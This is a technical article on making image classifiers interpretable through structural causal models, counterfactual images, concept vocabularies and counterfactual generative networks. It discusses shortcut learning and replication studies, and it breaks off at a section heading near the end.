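# Making image classifiers interpretable with explicit causal structure and counterfactual images

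## Shortcuts, causal models and counterfactual images

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label, such as "cow", usually with a score for every possible label. Most classifiers today are neural networks. A training procedure adjusts millions of numbers in the network until its labels match those that people gave to a large set of example pictures. The resulting rule is hard to read from those numbers, and it may differ from the one a person would use even when both give the same label. Making a classifier interpretable means finding out, in terms people understand, what its labels depend on.

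To make an image classifier interpretable, researchers can start by listing the *factors* of the photographed scene, meaning the properties that can vary, such as the object's shape, its texture or the background. A factor with a human name, and usually with labels in the data, is called a *concept*. The researchers then write down how the factors produce the image, change one factor, and check how the classifier's output responds. The standard example of why this is useful is a cow on grass.

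### Shortcuts

Most photographs of cows also show pasture. Training rewards only agreement with the labels, so a network that detects grass does nearly as well as one that detects cows. In an example from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), the commercial service ClarifAI labelled cows on an alpine pasture "cow" with a score of 0.99, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore".

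A few holiday pictures are weak evidence, but the same paper also reports a larger test. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from ten automatic wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. They then tested it on pictures taken on other days by the same cameras, and on pictures from nine cameras not used in training. The error rate was 19.06% at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones. Cropping each picture to a box around the animal lowered the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate at new locations was still more than twice as high. Lighting and camera type also vary between locations, so background alone may not explain the gap.

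Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) named the general pattern in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under changed conditions. Standard benchmarks miss shortcuts because people usually build them by randomly splitting one collection of pictures into a training set and a test set, so cows stand on grass in both. The paper's example is a small network that learned to distinguish stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the positions changed. Shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all fit the original data equally well, so testing on similar data cannot show which rule the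 network follows.

The link between grass and cows is a *spurious correlation*, meaning that it holds in the training data but can fail elsewhere. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes this from a shortcut, which occurs only when a model relies on the correlation. Spurious correlations can come from nature, as with waterbirds and water, or from how the pictures were gathered, for instance if a signature appears mainly on pictures of one kind of bird.

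In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how much image classifiers rely on backgrounds by separating objects from their backgrounds. They used nine broad classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that serves as a common benchmark. Networks trained on backgrounds alone reached about 40–50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. The team also pasted objects onto new backgrounds. Networks trained on all of ImageNet were 6 to 14 percentage points less accurate when the background came from a random class than when it came from the object's own class. Training on pictures with randomised backgrounds removed the correlation between background and class, and most of the networks' dependence on the background. Accuracy rose by 17.3 points on mismatched pictures but fell somewhat on ordinary ones, where the background is often useful evidence.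 People also use the background, but their recognition suffers less when it is missing.

Newer networks still rely on backgrounds. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted ImageNet objects onto 1,137 backgrounds and ranked the pairs by the distance in meaning between object and background. In all 35 models they tested, accuracy declined as the distance grew, by roughly 9 to 19 points from the closest pairs to the most distant. CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text, followed the same trend. With the object removed, six representative models still identified its exact class 13.3% of the time. The decline is an average across backgrounds, and on a minority of them, more often man-made settings than natural ones, accuracy rose with distance. The curve also changed shape when Bersch and colleagues measured distance with a dictionary-like hierarchy of words instead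 of with classifiers.

Heatmaps, or saliency maps, are a common tool for inspecting a single decision. They give each pixel one score for its importance. The shape and texture of a cow's flank occupy the same pixels, so a high score there doesn't show whether the classifier used the shape, the texture or both.

The user study *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) found that participants who saw heatmaps mentioned legs, outline and tail more often, and colour and background less. Some researchers use a heatmap's spread to judge whether a network relies on shape or texture. For example, *Learning Visual Representations for Transfer Learning by Suppressing Texture* (2020) takes broad maps that include outlines as a sign of attention to shape. This is plausible, but texture across the whole object could produce an equally broad map. Geirhos and colleagues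 test reliance on shape or texture more directly, with pictures in which the two conflict, and find that standard networks label a cat with elephant skin as an elephant.

### A causal model of a photograph

Pasting a cow onto a beach changes a cause of the picture and leaves the others alone. A *structural causal model* makes that idea exact. It is a set of equations, one per variable, and each equation computes its variable from its direct causes and a noise term that stands for everything the model leaves out. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, write the general form as

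X_i := f_i(PA_i, U_i),

where PA_i stands for the direct causes ("parents") of X_i, and U_i is the noise, independent of the noise in every other equation. The sign := means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side and never the reverse. An arrow from each cause to its effect turns the equations into a graph, which may contain no loops.

Take an imaginary collection of photographs, each with either a cow or a camel on either grass or sand. Four equations describe it.

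- A := U_A. The animal. Half the photographs show a cow and half a camel.
- B := h(A, U_B). The background. Nine times out of ten the animal stands in its usual place, grass for cows and sand for camels, and otherwise it stands in the other one.
- I := g(A, B, U_I). The image. The noise U_I covers pose, light, distance from the camera and the like.
- Ŷ := f(I). The classifier's prediction. It needs no noise term if the classifier always returns the same label for the same pixels.

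The graph therefore has arrows from A to B, from A and B to I, and from I to Ŷ, so the scene can affect the prediction only through the pixels.

Each equation is a *mechanism*. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that mechanisms are independent: changing one does not change the others, and knowing one gives no information about the others. In their example, Austria and Switzerland have different mixes of high and low weather stations, but altitude affects temperature in much the same way in both countries. Likewise, if the photographer moves to a country where cows and camels all graze on grass, h changes while g and f do not. The share of cows among grass pictures drops from 90% to 50%, and an unchanged classifier that relied on the old share fails.

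An *intervention* replaces a mechanism. For example, do(B = sand) replaces the equation for the background with B := sand, so the background no longer depends on the animal. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (Komanduri, Wu and colleagues, 2023) calls this a hard intervention. A soft intervention changes the equation but can leave the background dependent on the animal, for instance if the animals appeared in their usual place six times out of ten instead of nine.

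Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, draw essentially this graph for classifiers in general, with many factors instead of two. They draw the arrow from image to prediction thicker than the rest. Anyone who has the classifier can run f on any picture and get its exact output, but nobody has a formula for the natural g, which includes the objects, light, lens and signal processing. A researcher can substitute a simpler g, such as pasting a cut-out onto a new background, as Xiao and colleagues did. Pasting leaves its own traces, so they compared random backgrounds with pasted backgrounds of the right class rather than with the untouched photographs. Goyal and colleagues also point out that the notation relies on being able to change one factor while holding the others fixed, which is impossible when two factors exclude each other.

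The true animal A and the prediction Ŷ are at opposite ends of the graph, but they are easily confused because both can take the value "cow". Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) stress the difference in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*. The image always causes the prediction, but it rarely makes sense to say that the image causes the true attribute. Editing the pixels can change the prediction to "camel", but it doesn't change which animal was photographed. The equations for A, B and I describe the world, possibly incorrectly, while the equation for Ŷ describes the classifier, including its mistakes. If grass has a large effect on Ŷ, we therefore learn something about the classifier and nothing about cattle.

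Researchers disagree about whether the label is a cause of the image. *Robust Learning via Cause-Effect Models* (2011) argues that it can be, using handwriting as an example: a person intends to write a 7, and that intention moves the hand that produces the image. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) describes this view and two others, in which the image causes the label or hidden variables cause both. Much of the disagreement seems to come from different meanings of "label". A cow can be a cause of its photograph, but the word an annotator typed after looking at the photograph is an effect of it.

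### Seeing, doing and imagining

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Judea Pearl (2018) sorts questions into three levels. Association questions are about how likely y is when we observe x, P(y | x). Intervention questions are about how likely y is if somebody sets x, P(y | do(x)). Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a case that has already turned out another way. Information from a lower level is not enough to answer a question at a higher one, however much data there is.

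The example of cows and camels shows why. One classifier might recognise the animal perfectly and ignore the background, while another might output "cow" whenever there is grass.

| | Animal classifier | Grass classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on similar photographs | 100% | 90% |
| "Cow" among photographs that happen to show grass | 90% | 100% |
| "Cow" among photographs that happen to show sand | 10% | 0% |
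| "Cow" after do(B = grass) | 50% | 100% |
| "Cow" after do(B = sand) | 50% | 0% |

Both classifiers seem to depend heavily on grass when judged by association. The intervention distinguishes them because, afterwards, half the animals on each background are cows. The difference between the last two rows, which is 0 for one classifier and 100 points for the other, is an example of what Goyal and colleagues call the causal concept effect.

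That difference is an average over many photographs, so it can hide variation between them. A third classifier might recognise the animal when it is close to the camera but use the background when it is far away. If half the animals are far away, switching from sand to grass raises the share of "cow" labels from 25% to 75%. This doesn't show whether the grass mattered for a particular photograph of a cow. To find out, we need to change the grass to sand while keeping the cow at the same distance and in the same pose and light. In the equations, this means changing only B while U_I keeps its value. The classifier still labels a nearby cow "cow", but it now labels a distant one "camel".

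Schölkopf and colleagues note that a causal graph with probabilities is enough to compute interventions, but a counterfactual requires fixed values for the noise, and therefore the full structural model. Komanduri and colleagues describe computing a counterfactual in three steps, which are inferring the noise terms from what happened (*abduction*), changing the equation, and computing the result.

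Arrows between factors also affect counterfactual images. If we ask how a photograph of a cow on grass would have looked with a camel, the model changes the background to sand as well as changing the animal. This is because the cow was in its usual place, so U_B has the value "usual place", and a camel's usual place is sand. To get a camel on the same grass, we have to intervene on both factors, with do(A = camel, B = grass).

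A matched pair of pictures can also show that a classifier's score has dropped when its label stays the same. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) compare a picture x with a version x′ that lacks one visual cue. They calculate z_c(x) − z_c(x′), where z_c is the classifier's raw score for the label it gave to x. They discard pairs in which the edit failed, altered other content or left conspicuous traces, because the difference would then measure the effect of the editing as well as the cue.

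### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

Research on explaining automated decisions uses "counterfactual" in a different sense. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling a rejected loan applicant what would have led to approval, such as an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. Ideally, the explanation changes the input values as little as possible. The method is designed to require no knowledge of the world's causal structure. This makes it easy to apply, but it also means the method doesn't check whether the applicant's income could rise while everything else about them stayed the same.

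*From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) explains the contrast with an if-then sentence. Causal inference fixes the "if" and estimates the "then", whereas explanation methods fix the "then", a different output, and look for an "if" that produces it. For the cow, causal inference starts from sand and estimates what the picture and the prediction would have been. An explanation method starts from the output "camel" and searches for a small edit that produces it, which might be a patch of sand, a hump, or scattered pixel changes that match no nameable feature.

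Researchers still use the word "counterfactual" in different ways. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) accepts in principle any image that changes the classification and judges its quality by how close it is to the original. Bjøru and colleagues call such images "contrastive" and reserve "counterfactual" for the causal sense. *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), a review, reports that some other researchers also wouldn't call them counterfactuals. It also describes work that combines the two traditions by using a structural causal model to generate the images that explain a classifier.

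From here on, a *counterfactual image* is the image that would have resulted if one factor had been different and the noise terms had stayed the same. A *counterfactual explanation* is an edited input found by searching for a small change that alters the classifier's output; it need not respect any causal model. *Counterfactual Generative Networks* (Sauer and Geiger, 2021), which builds images from separate mechanisms for shape, texture and background, adds a useful third term. An *interventional image* has a changed factor but fresh noise, so changing a cow's background to sand produces a picture of some cow on sand, not the original cow. If the label stays the same, the search for a counterfactual explanation has failed, but a counterfactual image still provides evidence that the factor did not decide the label for that picture.

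## Choosing the factors and drawing the causal graph

A counterfactual image shows how a photograph would have looked with one factor changed. It depends on a causal model, so an auditor must first decide which factors to include and which of them affect one another. Anyone who builds a classifier from named concepts makes the same two decisions.

### The vocabulary

The explanation is expressed in terms of the named factors. Bjøru and colleagues took theirs from CelebA, a dataset of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces with yes-or-no labels for 40 attributes, such as "smiling" and "young". To explain two classifiers, one for youth and one for attractiveness, they kept the attributes that correlated most with each target. They warn against listing only the concepts that a classifier ought to use, because the audit could then miss unwanted behaviour.

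If the pictures have no concept labels, a language model can generate candidate concepts. De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues did this in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) for chest X-rays labelled only for whether the patient had a collapsed lung. They dropped candidates that were wordy, too similar to one another or absent from the data. A model trained on pictures and text then labelled each X-ray for the remaining concepts.

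A vocabulary is *complete* if its concepts carry enough information to recover the classifier's outputs. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) defines a completeness error that measures how far a vocabulary falls short of this. Let f(x) be the classifier's output for image x, and C(x) the image's concept values. The completeness error is the smallest root-mean-square difference between f(x) and g(C(x)) over all permitted functions g.

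A low error doesn't prove that the vocabulary contains the right concepts. The grass classifier from the imaginary cow and camel photographs outputs 1 for grass and 0 for sand. A vocabulary containing only the animal has an error of 0.3, compared with 0.5 for an empty vocabulary. If every cow stood on grass and every camel on sand, the error would be 0, even though the classifier uses only the background, which isn't in the vocabulary.

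The effect of leaving out an influential factor depends on the model's design. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts and then computes the label from those predictions alone, so it loses any information those concepts don't capture. De Felice and colleagues tested this on Asia, a simulated data set about lung disease. When they reduced the concepts to smoking alone, a simple bottleneck model's accuracy fell from 71.2% to 56.0%. Their own design, which also passes unnamed information from the input to the label, kept 70.8% accuracy, but part of its decision could no longer be traced to a named concept.

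A missing factor is harder to notice when the auditor is using generated images to explain an existing classifier. Bjøru and colleagues point out that a generator trained to change only "young" may also add grey hair as it ages a face, so the effect of hair colour is attributed to age. Listing "grey hair" as a factor too makes the generator more likely to keep the two separate.

It makes sense to treat concepts that exclude each other, such as "grass" and "sand", as values of one factor, background. In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) do something similar with separate labels by switching both members of an exclusive pair together.

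Concepts that always occur together are a harder problem. Rountree and colleagues used 112 attributes from CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, with the attributes labelled by species rather than by picture. They could not find enough pictures that differed in only one attribute, so they set one concept at a time to "absent" inside the network. This measures how the predicted label responds to the network's own concept value, which may differ from how it responds to a picture of the same bird without, for example, a yellow belly. An auditor who can't edit the pictures convincingly can still merge the inseparable concepts and report their joint effect.

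### Where the arrows come from

Domain knowledge settles some arrows easily. Age causes grey hair, for example, but dyeing hair grey doesn't make a person older. Other arrows are open to reasonable disagreement. In CelebA, gender correlates with both smiling and age. Bjøru and colleagues kept an arrow from gender to smiling because social expectations could make gender affect smiling. They drew none between gender and age because they attributed that correlation to how the dataset was collected. Even published reference graphs offer limited reassurance. Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, note that the six they used have no alternative annotations and no estimates of how far annotators agree.

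Causal discovery algorithms infer the arrows of a causal graph from data. The PC algorithm tests which variables are independent of each other once others are known, while GES searches for the graph with the best overall score. If two variables merely correlate, an arrow in either direction fits the data equally well, so both algorithms leave some edges without a direction. De Felice and colleagues gave those edges to a language model, along with retrieved documents, and asked it to orient or delete them. The table shows the number of mistaken edges on 10,000 simulated records from each of five networks whose true graph is known. Extra arrows count as mistakes, so the total can exceed the number of true arrows.

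| Network (true arrows) | PC | GES | Language model alone | GES, then language model with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia (8) | 6 | 3 | 13 | 1 |
| Sachs (17) | 10 | 17 | 20 | 7 |
| Insurance (52) | 26 | 19 | 351 | 18 |
| Alarm (46) | 13 | 13 | 543 | 10 |
| Hailfinder (66) | 45 | 22 | 107 | 22 |

The combination does best overall but still makes many mistakes on the larger networks. It also needs a lot of data. With 100 records instead of 10,000, it made 56 mistakes on Hailfinder. These conditions are favourable because the networks describe things like proteins and hailstorms, and the algorithms received the correct value of every variable. Concept labels for photographs are often noisier. In one test with images, De Felice and colleagues coloured handwritten digits so that all the odd ones were green. The algorithm drew an edge between colour and oddness, and the language model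 correctly removed it.

To examine why language models draw too many arrows, Kumar and colleagues asked 12 open-weight models whether the first variable directly causes the second, for every ordered pair in six causal graphs. The models wrongly answered yes for 40.0% of pairs with only an indirect link and 36.0% of pairs whose arrow runs the other way, compared with 28.2% of the remaining pairs where the correct answer was no. In more than 80% of the mistakes on indirect and reversed pairs, the models stated a confidence of at least 80%. They seem to detect that two variables are causally related, but not whether the link is direct or which way it runs. The largest model had 72 billion parameters, so the strongest commercial models of 2026 may do better.

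Language models may also do worse on new graphs than on famous ones. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) reports memorisation tests that cast doubt on the usual benchmarks. *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution between LLM-Based and Data-Driven Causal Discovery* (2026) finds that models recall the variable names of Sachs far better than those of five other benchmarks, which makes the improvement on Sachs in the table less convincing. *DMCD* (2026), however, tested the language model in its discovery method and found no evidence that the results came from memorised graphs. An auditor's graph of face attributes is probably not a famous benchmark, so the results on less familiar graphs are the safer guide.

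Good classification accuracy is no evidence that the arrows are right. De Felice and colleagues' classifier reached 61.9% when they altered 5% of the edges in the Alarm graph and 61.4% when they altered all of them. They rightly present this as robustness, but it also means that a wrong graph can go unnoticed.

### Direct, indirect and total effects

Arrows between factors matter because a factor can influence the classifier directly or through other factors. The *total effect* of ageing a face is the change in the score when age changes and everything that age affects changes with it. The *direct effect* is the change in the score when age changes and the other listed factors stay fixed. The *indirect effect* runs through those other factors, which are called mediators.

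Suppose an invented classifier scores faces for attractiveness. Let A be 1 for an old face and 0 for a young one, and let H be 1 for grey hair and 0 otherwise. The average score is

0.80 − 0.10 A − 0.20 H.

Ageing raises the chance of grey hair from 0.05 to 0.60. The average score is therefore 0.80 − 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.79 after do(A = 0), and 0.80 − 0.10 − 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.58 after do(A = 1). The total effect is a drop of 0.21, of which 0.10 is direct and 0.20 × (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.11 is indirect, through grey hair.

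An auditor who omits the arrow from age to hair will age each face without changing its hair colour. The auditor will then report that age lowers the score by 0.10, less than half the true total of 0.21, and list the 0.20 effect of grey hair separately. Leaving hair out of the vocabulary altogether could distort this estimate less. If the generator gives aged faces grey hair at the natural rate, the auditor finds the full 0.21 but doesn't learn that hair accounts for more than half of it.

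Bjøru and colleagues conclude from cases like this that the total effect is the same whether the vocabulary contains only age, age and hair, or every visible sign of age. The direct effect shrinks as the list of mediators grows, and reaches zero when the list is exhaustive. A direct effect therefore means little without the list of factors that the auditor held fixed.

The total effect is the one to report when the question is whether ageing lowers people's scores. The direct effect is for narrower questions, such as whether the classifier would still penalise age if everyone dyed their hair. Indirect effects help a developer decide which causal path to block.

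Omitting the arrow also changes results on real photographs. Bjøru and colleagues estimated how often adding makeup would reverse the label for young women without makeup whom their classifier had labelled unattractive (a "probability of sufficiency"). The estimate was 41.0% when makeup could also change the apparent shape of the nose and eyebrows, and 35.3% when it could not.

Direct and indirect effects don't always add up to the total effect. Suppose grey hair lowers the score by 0.20 on old faces but has no effect on young ones. Ageing then lowers the score by 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.22 in total. Ageing the faces while keeping grey hair as common as it is among the young lowers it by 0.11, and greying the hair of young faces doesn't change it. The remaining 0.11, half of the total, comes from changing both together. When there are several mediators, they can also depend on one another.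 Rountree and colleagues write the total as the direct effect, plus one indirect effect per mediator, plus a remainder for that dependence.

### Hidden common causes

The calculation assumed that ageing itself raises the chance of grey hair from 0.05 to 0.60, but frequencies counted in a collection of photographs may not measure the effect of ageing alone. For example, the collection might mix publicity shots of young actors who dye their hair with news pictures of older people who don't. The source of the picture would then be a hidden common cause, or confounder, of age and hair colour. If ageing alone would raise the chance of grey hair only to 0.40, the true indirect effect is 0.07 and the true total effect is 0.17, but the auditor still reports 0.11 and 0.21. The direct effect of 0.10 is unaffected, because the auditor measures it by editing age with hair held fixed, without using those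 frequencies.

Researchers often assume that there are no hidden common causes, an assumption that Komanduri and colleagues explain is called *causal sufficiency*. Bjøru and colleagues rely on it. So do De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues (2023) in *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models*, which presents image generators intended to estimate direct, indirect and total effects.

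If the graph has no arrow between two confounded factors, editing one won't change the other, but the classifier can still exploit their correlation. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, edited face photographs to change the person's apparent sex. The edits changed features such as the beard and jawline but were supposed to leave hair length alone, because it correlates with those features but isn't caused by them. The team then trained a classifier for blond hair to give the same answer to both versions of a face. The share of answers that changed with the edit fell from 10.26% to 2.53%. But among people with the same true hair colour, the largest gap between the sexes in the classifier's answers grew from 47.10 to 51.01 percentage points.

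Jung and colleagues attribute this to factors like hair length, which the classifier can use and the edit holds fixed. Another method, adding edited pictures to the training set, slightly narrowed the gap on the same collection, so the two goals don't always conflict. Still, an auditor who finds almost no effect of sex should also compare the error rates of men and women, and consider adding hair length to the vocabulary.

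### When the graph is uncertain

An auditor who can't decide between graphs can calculate the effect under each. In the invented example, the total effect of age is 0.21 with the arrow to hair and 0.10 without it. Weak knowledge can also usefully narrow the range of possible effects. If ageing never makes grey hair less common, the chance of grey hair after ageing is between 0.05 and 1. The total effect is then between 0.10 and 0.29, so the classifier penalises age whatever the exact value.

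Sometimes the arrows are known but the equations behind them are not, and the equations can't be determined exactly from any amount of data. Bjøru and colleagues therefore computed the range of answers from all equations that fit both the graph and the data. For makeup, the range was 40.1% to 44.2%. The 35.3% from editing makeup alone is below this range, so it understates the effect whichever of these equations is used. For rare combinations of factors, the range can be as wide as 0 to 100%, and two models that fit the data equally well can then give opposite explanations. These ranges also depend on the assumptions that the arrows are correct and that there are no hidden common causes.

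Language models can help to decide which arrows to examine. Kumar and colleagues asked the models each question in five wordings. For the larger models, keeping only arrows on which at least four wordings agreed removed 44.7% of the proposed arrows and raised the share of correct ones from 25.0% to 33.1%. About two-thirds of the remaining arrows were still wrong, so an expert still needs to check them. The expert should focus on arrows that would change the result. When Bjøru and colleagues aged the faces that their classifier had called young, including the arrows from age to grey hair and glasses made little difference. The label changed in 97.2% of cases with these arrows and 96.6% without them.

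## Generating images from separate shape, texture and background networks

After choosing the factors, an auditor needs pictures in which each factor varies on its own. An ordinary image generator doesn't supply them, because it reproduces the combinations in its training pictures. *What do you see in the following images?*, an explanation from Sauer and Geiger's Autonomous Vision Group, shows this with handwritten digits in which each digit has its own colour. A generator trained on them produces red zeros and yellow eights but no blue zeros. Sauer and Geiger report that giving the generator more internal dimensions doesn't solve the problem.

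The *counterfactual generative network* (CGN) has separate networks for shape, texture and background. Each network takes its own class label, so a user can generate a zero in the colour of an eight. A single CGN covers all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, whereas many earlier methods for separating factors worked only on toy data or on one category, such as birds.

### Three networks and a fixed rule

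The generator is itself a structural causal model with four equations.

- M := f_shape(Y₁, U₁). The mask, which marks the pixels that belong to the object.
- F := f_text(Y₂, U₂). The foreground, a sheet of the object's texture that fills the whole picture.
- B := f_bg(Y₃, U₃). The background, a scene without the object.
- X := C(M, F, B). The finished image.

Each Y is a class label, such as "ostrich". Each U is a list of random numbers that selects one of the many possible ostrich outlines, feather textures or landscapes. The first three equations are neural networks. The fourth is a rule that Sauer and Geiger wrote by hand and kept fixed during training. For each pixel,

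x = m·f + (1 − m)·b.

The image shows the foreground f where the mask m is 1, the background b where m is 0, and the average of the two at a soft edge where m = 0.5.

Under this rule, "shape" means only the object's silhouette. The position of an ostrich's eye is part of the foreground, so a classifier that recognises the bird from its face counts as relying on texture. The rule also has no term for the shadow an ostrich casts on the ground.

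The graph has no arrows between shape, texture and background, so the background changes only if the user changes the background's label or noise, unlike in the earlier model of cows and camels. This suits an auditor who wants to isolate one factor, but the model can't be used to infer what background a camel would usually have had.

### How each network learns its part

Sauer and Geiger had class labels but no labelled masks, textures or empty backgrounds, so they used two networks that other researchers had already trained. BigGAN generates a picture of a requested class from random noise, and U2-Net marks the most conspicuous object in a picture, whatever its class. For ImageNet, each of the three CGN networks starts as a copy of BigGAN. The copies are then trained with several losses (penalties that training tries to reduce) so that one generates shape, one texture and one background.

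The reconstruction loss keeps the combined image realistic. Each training step draws one label and one noise vector and gives both to an unchanged BigGAN and all three CGN networks. The loss measures how much the CGN's combined image differs from the target, BigGAN's image, both pixel by pixel and in the visual patterns that VGG16, a pretrained classifier, detects. Training therefore uses no real photographs. Sauer and Geiger also considered training a second network to tell real images from combined ones, which worked for digits but not for ImageNet.

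The reconstruction loss alone has a trivial solution. If the mask is 1 everywhere and the foreground network still behaves like BigGAN, the result matches the target perfectly without separating anything. The other losses are meant to prevent this.

Two of them apply to the mask. The shape network passes its BigGAN picture through U2-Net to obtain the mask. U2-Net alone isn't enough, because it can include parts of a tree in the mask for an elephant. Training changes the BigGAN copy so that it exaggerates the relevant object and makes it easier for U2-Net to pick out. The binary loss pushes each mask value towards 0 or 1:

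L_binary = Σ [−m_i log₂ m_i − (1 − m_i) log₂(1 − m_i)].

A pixel adds nothing if its value is 0 or 1, about 0.47 if it is 0.9, and the maximum of 1 if it is 0.5.

The mask-size loss prevents masks that cover almost everything or almost nothing. With μ as the average mask value and τ = 0.1, it is

L_mask = max(0, τ − μ) + max(0, μ − (1 − τ)).

The loss is zero when the object fills between 10% and 90% of the picture, as Sauer and Geiger describe in words. But the second term of the formula printed in their paper is max(0, μ − τ), which makes the whole loss equal to |μ − τ| and pulls every mask towards exactly 10%. An object that fills 30% of the picture has a loss of 0.2 under the printed formula and zero under the version above. Bagad, Hilders and colleagues (2022) repeated the study in *[Re] Reproducibility Study of "Counterfactual Generative Networks"* and reprinted the same formula, so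 a model rebuilt from the formula in either paper would have the same pull towards 10%.

For texture, the program cuts 36 squares of 15 × 15 pixels from the parts of the combined picture where the mask is closest to 1. It arranges them in a 6 × 6 grid and enlarges the grid to the full 256 × 256 pixels. The texture loss compares visual patterns in this grid and in the foreground. Since the grid contains pieces of the object but not its outline, the foreground gradually becomes a sheet of fur, feathers or metal. The squares are large enough to preserve small structures such as an eye.

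The background network uses U2-Net to remove the object. Its loss measures how much of the background image U2-Net detects as a conspicuous object, so the object shrinks during training and finally disappears. The BigGAN copy fills the gap with plausible scenery. Sauer and Geiger attribute this mainly to BigGAN's existing ability to generate realistic backgrounds, since the network only has to learn to leave out the object. They rejected standard methods for filling gaps in images because the older ones were too slow and the neural ones worked poorly on generated images.

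The total loss is a weighted sum, with weights of 100 for the pixel differences, 5 for the reconstruction patterns, 300 for binary masks, 500 for mask size, 5 for texture and 2,000 for the background. These weights also compensate for the different scales of the losses, so they don't rank the losses by importance.

The version for digits is simpler and uses no pretrained networks. A second texture network replaces the background network, because a digit's background needs no overall layout. Each texture network cuts its picture into pieces and shuffles them, which destroys any digit shape. This shuffling replaces the patch comparison.

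### A billion class combinations

The three networks always receive the same label during training, but afterwards a user can give each a different one. With 1,000 ImageNet classes, there are one billion combinations of shape, texture and background, and only 1,000 of these have three matching labels, as in training. One of Sauer and Geiger's examples combines the shape of a cottontail rabbit with the texture of a cabbage and a background from the class "valley". The noise adds variety within each combination.

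The user can change one factor in a generated image by changing its label and keeping the other two labels and all the noise fixed. For example, if the CGN has generated a rabbit in a valley, replacing the texture label with "cheetah" produces a new foreground but leaves every pixel of the mask and background unchanged. The result is a counterfactual image in the strict sense, although the original is also generated. With new noise, it would be only an interventional image.

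A CGN starts from noise and has no abduction step, so an auditor can use it to find out how a classifier responds to generated rabbits in general, but not why it mislabelled a particular photograph. Sauer and Geiger mainly used the generated images to train classifiers that depend on a chosen factor.

### What happens without each loss

Sauer and Geiger tested the losses by removing one at a time. They measured realism with the *inception score*, which is high when a separate classifier labels the pictures confidently and the labels are varied. They calculated it on pictures with three matching labels, because it is not meaningful for pictures with mismatched labels, such as a rabbit with the texture of a cabbage. They also recorded the average mask value. A value near 1 means the foreground network is producing the whole picture, and a value near 0 means the background network is. They call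 either case *mask collapse*. The table shows their results beside those of Bagad and colleagues.

| Loss removed | Inception score, original | Inception score, replication | Average mask, original | Average mask, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape (both mask losses) | 85.9 | 100.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Texture | 198.4 | 186.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Background | 195.6 | 200.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reconstruction | 38.4 | 19.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
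| None | 130.2 | 156.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The unchanged BigGAN has an inception score of 202.9. The complete CGN scores well below this, while two of the incomplete versions come close. Their high scores are a sign of failure, because a network that hasn't separated shape, texture and background still produces BigGAN's pictures. Better separation tends to reduce realism here, so a good inception score is weak evidence that a generator is useful for explaining a classifier.

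Sauer and Geiger found that the masks collapsed without the texture loss, and used this as evidence that the loss is necessary. When Bagad and colleagues removed the loss in their replication, the masks did not collapse. They still agreed that the loss is needed, because they inspected the images and found background in the foregrounds. An acceptable average mask therefore doesn't guarantee separate factors. Bagad and colleagues ran most experiments only once and describe their findings as indicative.

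The difference between 130.2 and 156.1 is hard to interpret because the score depends on how many pictures are used, and the original paper doesn't give that number. Bagad and colleagues chose 2,000 because that gave scores similar to the published ones. In a second replication, *[Re] Counterfactual Generative Networks*, Ankit, Ambekar and colleagues (2022) scored pictures from the published CGN and found that their score levelled off at 198 as they added more. The loss of realism may therefore be smaller than the original table suggests, although Sauer and Geiger acknowledge that CGN's pictures look less realistic than BigGAN's.

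The replications also estimated longer training times than Sauer and Geiger, who reported 12 hours on a single graphics card, compared with up to 48 hours on 512 specialised processor cores for BigGAN. Bagad and colleagues estimated more than 200 hours with the default settings in the published code, then found another settings file that reduced the time to about 20 hours. Ankit and colleagues estimated 167 hours for 1.2 million steps with the default settings and did not attempt the training.

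Training was difficult even on digits. When Bagad and colleagues trained a CGN on them from scratch, some masks collapsed into a black disc with a white border and stayed that way. Handwritten digits rarely touch the edge of the picture, so they added a loss that penalised mask values within three pixels of the edge, and collapse became less common. Ankit and colleagues saw coloured digits lose their shape during training. They added a loss that compares brightness, contrast and structure, which gave crisper outlines on digits with natural textures. But on plain coloured digits, classifiers trained on the new pictures did worse.

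### Where the separation fails

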